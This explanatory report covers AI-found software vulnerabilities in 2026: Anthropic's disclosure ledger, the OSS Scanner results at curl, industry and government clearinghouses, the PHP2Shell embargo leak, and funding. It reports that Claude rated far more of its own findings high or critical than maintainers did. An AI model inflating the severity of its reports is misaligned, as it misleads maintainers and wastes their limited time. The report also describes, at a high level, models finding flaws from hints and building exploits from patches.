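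His argument about duplicates is weaker. Garrity took their rise from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, and the jump came from a clean-up for the November update. The clean-up is still embarrassing, because Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates, so maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

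There is better evidence for Garrity's underlying worry. By September, 18 of the flaws Anthropic had revealed were known to have had patches before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck says AISLE found one of them, in the encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

Garrity also doubts the 94.2% rate of confirmed findings. The rate covers only the candidates that the security firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It can therefore be accurate but still be a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers.

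The severity ratings are less reliable than the findings. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO critical, the outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Exploiting the flaw would require a powerful credential and would only let an attacker read data. Part of the gap probably comes from how Anthropic chooses what to report. If it picks the findings that look most serious, it will pick many that Claude has overrated.

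By November Garrity had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. That is far below the thousands of serious flaws Anthropic described in April, but the count leaves out fixes that maintainers shipped without an advisory and most of those that partners made in their own products. Outsiders can therefore confirm only a small part of what the company says it has found.

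Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in Rejetto's HTTP File Server. Garrity sees this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about danger. But Anthropic would also hope for a low number, because if maintainers fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, there will be no attack to record. Attackers use only about 1% of all published flaws, and two cases are too few to tell whether these flaws are different.

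His complaint that Anthropic is pushing work onto maintainers is much harder to answer. On 8 October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. The maintainers now do the checking that Anthropic's outside firms would have done. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company could not check findings fast enough.

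Projects must apply to join the service, can pause its reports, and do not face a fixed deadline for unreviewed findings. Anthropic recommends it only for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which penetration testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough to report, found 11 real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation found the reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could check immediately.

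In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days, it had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to those early reports. The third is close to Garrity's argument.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla had one of the best results. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla and Anthropic had worked together before. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier collaboration, in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

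The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had a very different experience. Mythos Preview had already disappointed them in May, when only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported held up. They joined OSS Scanner in late October, and on 5 November they received an automated email with 45 more reports. Garrity cites an early count of 34 published reports, in which the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

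The final result was worse for the scanner, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Of the 45 reports, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem in the code, but only five pointed to a security problem. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and the other as medium, so it had not oversold them. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability, and a few more reports might have been accepted under the old standard.

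Some of the difference between the two projects comes from the code. Firefox is a huge program that runs code from any website a user visits. Curl is smaller, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, which led to perhaps a dozen or more CVE entries before Mythos Preview was tried. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then found six flaws that received CVE entries. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a rival scanner, but Stenberg's public posts support the account. The vulnerabilities left in curl had become hard to find.

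Who did the work mattered at least as much. Mozilla tested the model on its own browser, and its engineers could check a flaw, write the fix and put it in the next release. Curl's maintainers received all 45 reports in one bundle. Stenberg entered them into the project's public bug tracker over several days to ease the load on the team. He found the reports far too long. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but a person usually had to work out the fix. Almost two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

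The two results are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports 271 fixes for Firefox, but not how serious those flaws were or how many findings Mozilla rejected. Mozilla may have rejected many bad reports too. The difference is that Mozilla had the staff to do so, and its own engineers ran the search.

Projects can avoid some of the wasted effort without hiring anyone. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, had its projects write threat models before scanning. A threat model describes what a program is supposed to protect against. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less and produced fewer findings that the project wouldn't consider security problems. OSS Scanner also accepts instructions about which inputs could be malicious and how to rate severity. Curl's results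 suggest that such instructions are worth writing before the first scan.

### Why open-source projects fell behind

Mosk found that the partner firms had not become slower at fixing the flaws he could measure. Like Mozilla, a large company can decide when to scan its code and how many findings to deal with at once, and it pays people who know the code. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for how Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, at about the same time, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

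Open-source maintainers cannot control how many reports they receive, because anyone can scan their code. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) describes a flood of AI-written reports, often vague or wrong, that volunteers were receiving even before Mythos Preview. Better models have since made the reports more accurate without making the job easier, because a maintainer can quickly close a nonsensical report but has to investigate a plausible one. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because a flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it.

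By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average may understate how long fixes take, because it presumably includes only flaws already patched and not those still waiting.

AI can do part of the work. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, and offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. But someone who understands the project still has to review each patch, because AI-written fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities. A project with one or two active maintainers can fix flaws only as fast as they can review the patches. Grants can pay for more hours of review, but a new reviewer needs time to learn the code.

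### What an unfixed flaw means for users

Anthropic doesn't make a program worse by reporting a flaw that was already there. But the longer the flaw stays unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it, perhaps with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Until the disclosure period ends, users can do very little about a particular flaw, since the ledger does not name the affected program. If the deadline passes without a patch, Anthropic's policy is normally to publish anyway. A company with a security team could then switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the program from the internet. But attackers can read the same report, and a person whose home router contains the flaw will probably never hear about it.

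Users stay exposed until they install a patch, and from January many large organisations will still be installing patches when Anthropic publishes the full details. The company advises them to test and install patches faster, and to rely more on protections that work against many attacks, such as secure default settings, a second login step and detailed activity logs.

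## Sharing findings across the industry: promises, clearinghouses and legal duties

Before a software flaw becomes public, whoever found it can tell others who might help fix it or protect users from it. Several groups tried to organise this sharing in 2026, and they had to decide how many people should know about an unfixed flaw.

### What the Glasswing partners promised

Project Glasswing had the loosest terms. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes it could disclose.

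The partners' promise binds them to very little, because it sets no deadline or minimum and lets each partner judge what it can share. A partner may have a good reason to hold back, such as a contract with a customer or a flaw that is still unpatched, but it could also stay silent because another partner is a competitor. Any stricter terms would have to be in private agreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the launch and well before the deadline it had set itself. But it has reported the partners' findings mostly as totals, such as the 129,000 verified flaws in its October survey, and other companies can't use a total to work out which of their programs to check.

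Outsiders see the partners' results mainly through ordinary patches and CVE entries. One member, Chainguard, has published more. It sells secured versions of open-source software and joined Glasswing after the launch. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company describes a six-hour run of Mythos that found over a dozen confirmed flaws in one open-source project. Most of them would let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

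Companies can share several kinds of information. A bank that finds a flaw in an open-source library, for example, can report it to the library's maintainer, who can fix it for everyone. OpenAI has had a written policy for such reports since June 2025 (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). The bank can also warn other companies that use the library, so they can block attacks or prepare to install the fix. Or it can share general lessons, such as how to instruct the AI model and sort its reports.

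Sharing general lessons carries little risk because they don't reveal a particular flaw. The software's maintainer has to know about a flaw in any case. The difficult decision is whether to warn other users, because a warning can protect many people but also increases the number who might leak the flaw.

In April, Anthropic hoped that an independent body would eventually take over this work. Within about three months of the launch, two new bodies existed, one run by industry and one by the US government.

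### Akrites: one response team for open-source code

Thousands of products may contain the same open-source library, and every company that uses it can now scan it with AI. The maintainer may then get "the same vulnerability described five different ways from five reporters in one week", according to the website of Akrites, a project meant to prevent this.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding organisations. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, Red Hat and Chainguard. Their findings go to one shared response team, which follows a single disclosure process:

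1. It takes in reports.
2. It checks them and merges duplicates.
3. It prepares a fix.
4. It coordinates the release, so that everyone involved publishes at the same time.

The fix goes into the project's own code, on the maintainer's terms, so all users can get it. Otherwise, several companies might write different patches for the same flaw and ship them only to their own customers.

Founding members contribute engineers, security expertise and money, though the foundation did not say how much. Other organisations can join if they contribute engineers or money to the security of critical open-source software.

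The foundation was vaguer about who learns of a flaw early. It calls the process "confidentiality-first" and uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. But it did not specify whether every member can see an unfixed flaw or only the engineers working on it. It also promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can reach their systems. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants to measure success by how many systems have the patch, not by when the patch is released. If the foundation's promise means that banks and power companies get fixes before the public, they will be safer, but more people will know about each flaw during the embargo.

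Some critical packages have no active maintainer to accept a fix. For these, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release its own repaired version of the latest code.

### The August debate

Akrites's role of last resort caused some alarm on oss-security, a public mailing list where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities. One contributor had heard that Akrites would take over any project that did not fix its flaws "fast enough". David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, corrected this on 3 August in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Wheeler, 2026), pointing out that the role applies only where there is no active maintainer.

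His correction is accurate, but the foundation's announcement does not define "active". Many maintainers are volunteers who take weeks to reply, and slow replies are common with so many AI-found flaws still waiting for a fix. The worry would be reasonable again if Akrites treated a maintainer's long silence as absence.

Another contributor, Albert Veli, thought Akrites might duplicate the private list on which Linux distributors already coordinate. Alan Coopersmith replied that the distributors' list is used only for the last of the four steps. Projects write to it after they have checked and fixed a flaw, so that distributors can prepare and test their packages.

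Francis Perron, who directs the Akrites response team, explained in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that the team would normally check each finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before passing anything on to a project. This would spare maintainers much of the work that curl's team had with its 45 automated reports.

It also means that engineers from other companies may know about a flaw before the project's maintainer does, for as long as it takes them to write the patch. Perron said the team would try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes, and that some projects would be exceptions to the default. Early involvement also helps because the maintainer usually knows best what a patch might break.

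### Athena: patches for old versions

Chainguard runs its own programme, Athena, designed for the many companies that use years-old versions of software. Akrites mostly leaves these companies out because it repairs the latest version of a program. Sometimes a project fixes a flaw in its newest code without filing a CVE entry. Security scanners then don't warn about the flaw in older versions, so companies keep using them.

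Between June and September, Athena received more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. Chainguard planned to start publishing on 28 September with about 50 of these silently fixed flaws. Where a project doesn't accept fixes for old versions, Chainguard publishes the patch in a public collection, with an advisory listing the affected versions.

Such an advisory also points attackers to old software that still has the flaw. But the fix was already visible in the project's public code, perhaps for years, so the advisory probably helps users more than attackers. Chainguard has a commercial interest in drawing attention to insecure old versions, because it sells secure ones.

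Athena is less of a rival to Akrites than it might appear, because the company sends its most dangerous findings through Akrites under embargo and publishes only low-risk ones itself.

### Gold Eagle: the government's clearinghouse

A clearinghouse collects findings from many sources, checks them and passes them on. The US government launched one, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. President Trump had ordered it in June, in the executive order that also set up the review of unreleased models.

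The Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies, infrastructure operators and open-source developers can submit flaws that AI has found. The government also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for more. Engineers from government and industry then check the findings and decide which to fix first.

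Gold Eagle passes the results to the software's makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used to coordinate disclosure. Infrastructure operators and government agencies are supposed to get a ranked list of problems and fixes. The White House (2026) also wants to reduce duplicate scanning, which would save money if several companies are searching the same code with an expensive model.

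Gold Eagle was already collecting flaws at its launch, but officials were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. This order is risky because a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to a thief from the first day.

Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces this to section 2(d) of the order, which calls for voluntary collaboration with industry. The White House also built Gold Eagle on agencies' existing powers, so it had no new law to compel anyone to take part. During the negotiations over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to participate, but the White House named no participating company in its launch announcement.

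Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thinks smaller operators could benefit most from shared findings. A town's water utility can't afford to search its software with a frontier model, but it could act on a warning from someone who has searched the same software. Such warnings depend on larger companies contributing what they find.

### Why companies might not share with the government

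A company that reports an unfixed flaw in its own product creates a record that it knew about the flaw. If attackers exploit the flaw before it is fixed, a customer or regulator could use that record against the company. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former government security chief, who sees too little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws. He wants Congress to add clearer protection.

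The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action over what they share. It also keeps shared information confidential and lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether these protections cover everything they would do with Gold Eagle, and to look for contract terms that fill any gaps.

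When Wiley Rein wrote this in early September, the law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. In July, a White House official had told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

Some companies may also fear that the government will use their flaws instead of fixing them. Under the order, the clearinghouse's members include the director of the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The NSA once developed an exploit for a flaw in Windows and reportedly kept the flaw secret for about five years. Microsoft could fix it only after the NSA feared that someone had stolen the exploit, which the WannaCry worm used in 2017.

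The 2015 law is somewhat reassuring because it allows the government to use shared information only for listed purposes, which include protecting systems and investigating certain crimes, but not attacking foreign computers. That limit applies only if the law is in force and covers the submission, and it does not stop the NSA from using a flaw it found on its own.

There is no public evidence that anyone has misused a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle. The NSA also has a defensive role. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, it joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing guidance on coordinated disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But a foreign company deciding whether to submit a flaw has to trust the NSA without being able to check what it does.

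### What European and Chinese law requires

The European Union and China require companies by law to report some flaws to the authorities. The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies from 11 September 2026. China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products date from 2021.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Companies that supply network products in China |
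| What they report | Flaws in their products that attackers have already used | Flaws in their products, used or not |
| Deadline | First warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix | Two days |
| Who receives it | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The EU and Chinese duties differ mainly in what triggers a report. If Mythos finds an unexploited flaw in a company's router, the EU duty does not apply, but a Chinese company would have two days to report the flaw to the ministry. Attackers exploit only about 1% of published flaws, so the EU duty should cover a small fraction of what AI finds, while China's covers nearly all of it, including the unused zero-days that spies would want most.

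In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft linked increased use of zero-days by Chinese state groups to the first year of the Chinese rules. The timing fits, but Microsoft could not show that any particular attack began with a company's vulnerability report.

China has also made clear that it expects to hear about flaws quickly. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer followed normal coordinated disclosure by reporting Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used logging tool, to the tool's maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

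Dozens of security experts criticized the EU's duty in a 2023 open letter, warning that reporting unpatched flaws to governments within 24 hours would create a tempting target for thieves and might help intelligence agencies. The final law lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on to other countries for security reasons. Attackers are already using the flaws that must be reported, so at least one adversary knows about each flaw before the government does.

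Another part of the EU law, which applies from December 2027, could matter more for AI-found flaws. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Glasswing's partners share such findings "to the extent they're able", but the EU law will make this kind of sharing a legal duty for products sold in the EU.

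### PHP2Shell: an embargo with nearly 100 companies

The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 show how hard it is to keep a secret that many people need to know. One flaw was in how PHP manages memory. If a request used up its allotted memory at a particular moment, PHP could abandon some half-prepared data and later use it as if it were complete. On one common type of web server, a stranger could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran.

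A developer working for the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds work on the language, noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

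In this case, having more people look at the flaw clearly helped. On 11 August the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz followed on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more attack methods in September. The reports overlapped, but together they showed how serious the problem was, and fixing it became the team's top priority.

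The fix then had to reach users. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install PHP from a Linux distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or in a ready-made package called a container image. Each supplier had to prepare its own update. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Wiz also contacted large cloud hosts. The PHP team worked with Cloudflare and other firewall companies, which could block attacks on websites that had not updated yet. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, said that close to 100 companies were working under the embargo by the end.

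It held for over two months and then fell apart within days:

| Date in October (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 | Chainguard gets the full details. Amazon records an attempt to exploit one of the flaws |
| 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers appear online. PHP moves the release from the 22nd to the 21st |
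| 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes container images with the fix |
| 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

The first leak contained no technical details and gave the wrong severity score, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Chainguard received an even vaguer hint, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his team found the flaw by giving a frontier model a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. Katie Moussouris, who has organised large disclosures since 2008, concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands" (Moussouris, 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). Chainguard was on the defenders' side, but an attacker who heard the same rumour could have run a similar search.

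### Was Chainguard right to publish early?

Chainguard, like other distributors, received the official patch in advance, but it released its images more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Six hours is plenty of time for this, since Mythos Preview took less than an hour to build its first exploit from a Firefox patch.

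*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports three reasons that Lorenc gave: his team had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, a lot was already public, and other security companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Lorenc also said that Chainguard had made the images available to everyone, not just its customers, and that he had told the group immediately.

Adermann disputed much of this. He said that companies had reported people probing the flaw and trying to exploit it, but no confirmed success, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Neither man says exactly who knew and when, so Lorenc may have told other members of the group but not the PHP team.

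Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that PHP had publicly reserved the right to release early if details came out or if there was "evidence of active exploitation". Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies saw attempts before the patches. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether attempts count as exploitation. For its own purposes, the EU's law does not count attempts alone, because it requires reliable evidence that an attacker has actually exploited the flaw. Barnes argues for a similar standard on the practical ground that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first attempt would never last.

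Lorenc's best argument is that his own team found the flaw easily, so others presumably could too. But that was a reason to urge PHP to release the fix sooner for everyone. By publishing on its own, Chainguard helped people who could switch to its images that morning and gave attackers more information to use against everyone else. Lorenc later apologised for the stress he had caused the maintainers but stood by the decision.

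The six hours may not have done much harm, because the PHP Foundation had found no working public exploit by the official release. Embargoes are usually just informal agreements, so breaking one has few formal consequences. Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites, and the Linux Foundation's announcement of Akrites mentions no penalty for members who publish early.

### After the release

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October while companies and governments dealt with the flaws, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might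 never get a patch. Many of these servers run older versions that the PHP project no longer supports, although its team helped distributors prepare fixes for some of those versions.

The fix was also incomplete. Volker Dusch, who coordinated the work for the foundation, had explained that the same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP and that missing one would be a problem. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October fix had left open. A wider group of reviewers might have noticed the gap before the release, but more people could also have leaked the flaw.

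### How many people to tell

A simple calculation shows why large embargoes tend to fail. Suppose that every organisation that knows about a flaw has the same chance *p* of leaking it before the release, and that these chances are independent. With *n* organisations:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 organisations and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, and real organisations differ a lot, but the total risk can be large even when each organisation is careful. A longer embargo also gives each of them more time to make a mistake like Calif's.

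Telling one more organisation usually helps less as the group grows. A large Linux distributor can protect everyone who gets PHP through it, and a firewall company can protect customers who never update. The hundredth company told probably protects far fewer people. A coordinator can therefore get most of the benefit by telling a few large suppliers first and the others only shortly before the release.

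But organisations left out of the group, such as small web hosts, start preparing at the same moment as the attackers. Akrites ties membership to contributions of engineers or money, and Gold Eagle gives priority to American critical infrastructure, so both are likely to favour organisations that are already better protected than most. Firewall rules help a little, because they can protect a small host that doesn't know about the flaw.

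Each new clearinghouse also creates another collection of unfixed flaws to protect. Anthropic and Chainguard now hold thousands of these flaws, and Akrites and Gold Eagle are building their own collections. A single theft could be much worse than the PHP2Shell leak, which involved two flaws. These organizations can reduce the risk by sending flaws to maintainers quickly and keeping few details afterwards, but they will hold the details for months when a maintainer has a long backlog.

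Moussouris compares PHP2Shell with an earlier flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, who found the DNS flaw, brought many companies together to fix it in secret. They designed the patches to make the flaw hard to work out, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out, but by then careful users had had time to install them.

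A coordinator today would probably get less time that way, because models are good at working out a flaw from its patch and there are far too many researchers to ask for silence. A shorter embargo reduces the risk of a leak, but large groups need time. PHP took 71 days to release a fix after Calif's report. Under Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, a similar flaw reported on 11 August would become public on 10 September, almost six weeks before PHP released its fix, unless Anthropic agreed to an exception.

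## Who pays for defensive security work

AI has made software flaws cheap to find, but checking and fixing them still takes time and money. Many open-source projects rely on donations for this work, and in 2026 the donors included several companies that sell AI models.

AI companies give much of their support as usage credits, which let the recipient use the donor's model for free. Since April, Anthropic has pledged up to $135 million in credits and $4 million in cash. Much of the industry's cash goes through two Linux Foundation bodies. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and for experts who work with open-source projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports maintainers with tools and standards.

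| Programme in 2026 | Amount | What it provides | Who decides where it goes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grants, March | $12.5 million | Grants | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Helping maintainers handle reports and fix flaws |
| Glasswing credits, April | Up to $100 million | Use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Finding and fixing flaws in partners' own code and open-source code |
| Anthropic's gifts, April | $2.5 million and $1.5 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF; the Apache Software Foundation | Helping maintainers respond to AI |
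| Patch the Planet, June | No figure announced | Engineers' time, OpenAI subscriptions and credits | OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Claude credits | Anthropic | Patching, automation and safer designs |

Some of these amounts may overlap. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists seven donors to the March grants, but AWS names only five companies, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google. AWS gave $2.5 million, and five equal shares would make exactly $12.5 million, so the $2.5 million that Anthropic announced three weeks later may be its share. If so, Anthropic's only new cash gift in April was the $1.5 million for Apache.

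### What credits buy and what cash buys

Once the credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Suppose a scan uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens:

cost of one scan = 10 × $25 + 1 × $125 = $375

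At that price, $100 million in credits buys about 267,000 scans. A thorough search can cost much more. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000, so the credits would cover about 5,000 searches at that price.

The $4 million in cash buys 40,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, or about 20 people working full time for a year. If each of the 267,000 scans produced one report that took an hour to check, checking the reports would take almost seven times that many hours, not counting the time needed to write patches.

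This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because many of the credits went to companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which can pay engineers to deal with the results. A credit is worth much less to a project with one volunteer, who may already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic has not published how much of the $100 million paid for scans of open-source code.

In April, credits gave access to Mythos Preview, which cash could not buy because the model was not on general sale. Anthropic also offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, according to a post by Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026).

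### What a credit costs the donor

Giving away $1 million in credits may cost a company less than giving $1 million in cash. It may lose only the cost of running its model, which is probably lower than the list price, and credits that nobody uses cost it almost nothing. The Glasswing announcement gives the credits' face value but not Anthropic's costs. If running the model cost 40% of the list price (an invented figure), the $375 scan would cost Anthropic $150, and the full $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million if they were all used.

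Credits also help the donor find customers. A company that has built its scanning around a model during a free period may then pay to keep using it. The recipient can't spend the credits on a cheaper model or on a programmer.

The credits could cost Anthropic much closer to their face value if computing capacity is scarce, because a free scan might then displace one that a customer would have paid for. Anthropic's cost matters more for judging its generosity than for judging how useful the credits are, since a project that needs a scan gets the same scan whatever it costs Anthropic. Credits are the wrong kind of help for a project that needs a reviewer, even if they cost Anthropic their full price.

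### More reports than projects can handle

The more serious criticism is that free scanning adds to maintainers' work. Trail of Bits engineers spent a week using OpenAI's models on open-source code, and the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) concludes that finding bugs is now the easy part and the expensive work comes afterwards.

Curl's maintainers received 45 reports from Anthropic's free OSS Scanner in November and are considering leaving the service if its findings stay so minor. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concedes that other people with AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. A free scan may therefore replace some reports a project would have received anyway.

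Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, said in the March announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", but he thought OpenSSF had the people and resources to help overworked maintainers sort AI-generated reports.

The donors largely accept the criticism. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), Anthropic admitted in October that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June, it was talking to outside organisations about greatly expanding the review and patching of open-source flaws.

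Its Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, is partly a response to this problem. The $35 million is for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and it has three purposes:

- patching known flaws in widely used projects
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work

Anthropic planned to start the fund with a few large pilot grants and to announce the first recipients within weeks. The fund gives Claude credits, although the technology site TNW (2026) described it as money aimed at "the real bottleneck", meaning patching. An organisation can use the credits to have Claude draft a patch, but it needs other money to pay the person who reviews it.

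The donors expect AI to take over more of that work. Stormy Peters, who leads open-source strategy at AWS, argued in the March announcement that the models creating these challenges can also solve them through better tools and automation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching. If that works, credits will buy much of what maintainers now need. For now it is still a plan, and maintainers are short of time.

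### Paying for engineers

In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's main programme for open-source maintainers, an engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on a project, looking for flaws and writing patches. Maintainers apply to take part and agree with the engineers beforehand on where help would be most useful. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure. Selected maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, and projects can get credits for OpenAI's models.

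The engineers check every security finding before a maintainer sees it. They do this because, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's models find many real flaws but also produce many false positives, which would add to the backlog. With OSS Scanner, the project has to do this checking itself.

OpenAI has not given a cost for Patch the Planet. At the $100 an hour used above, a week of an engineer's time would cost $4,000, so Anthropic's $4 million in cash could have paid for 1,000 weeks. Specialist firms probably charge much more per hour. An older OpenAI grant programme had a $1 million fund, paid out in increments of $10,000 as credits, cash or other support.

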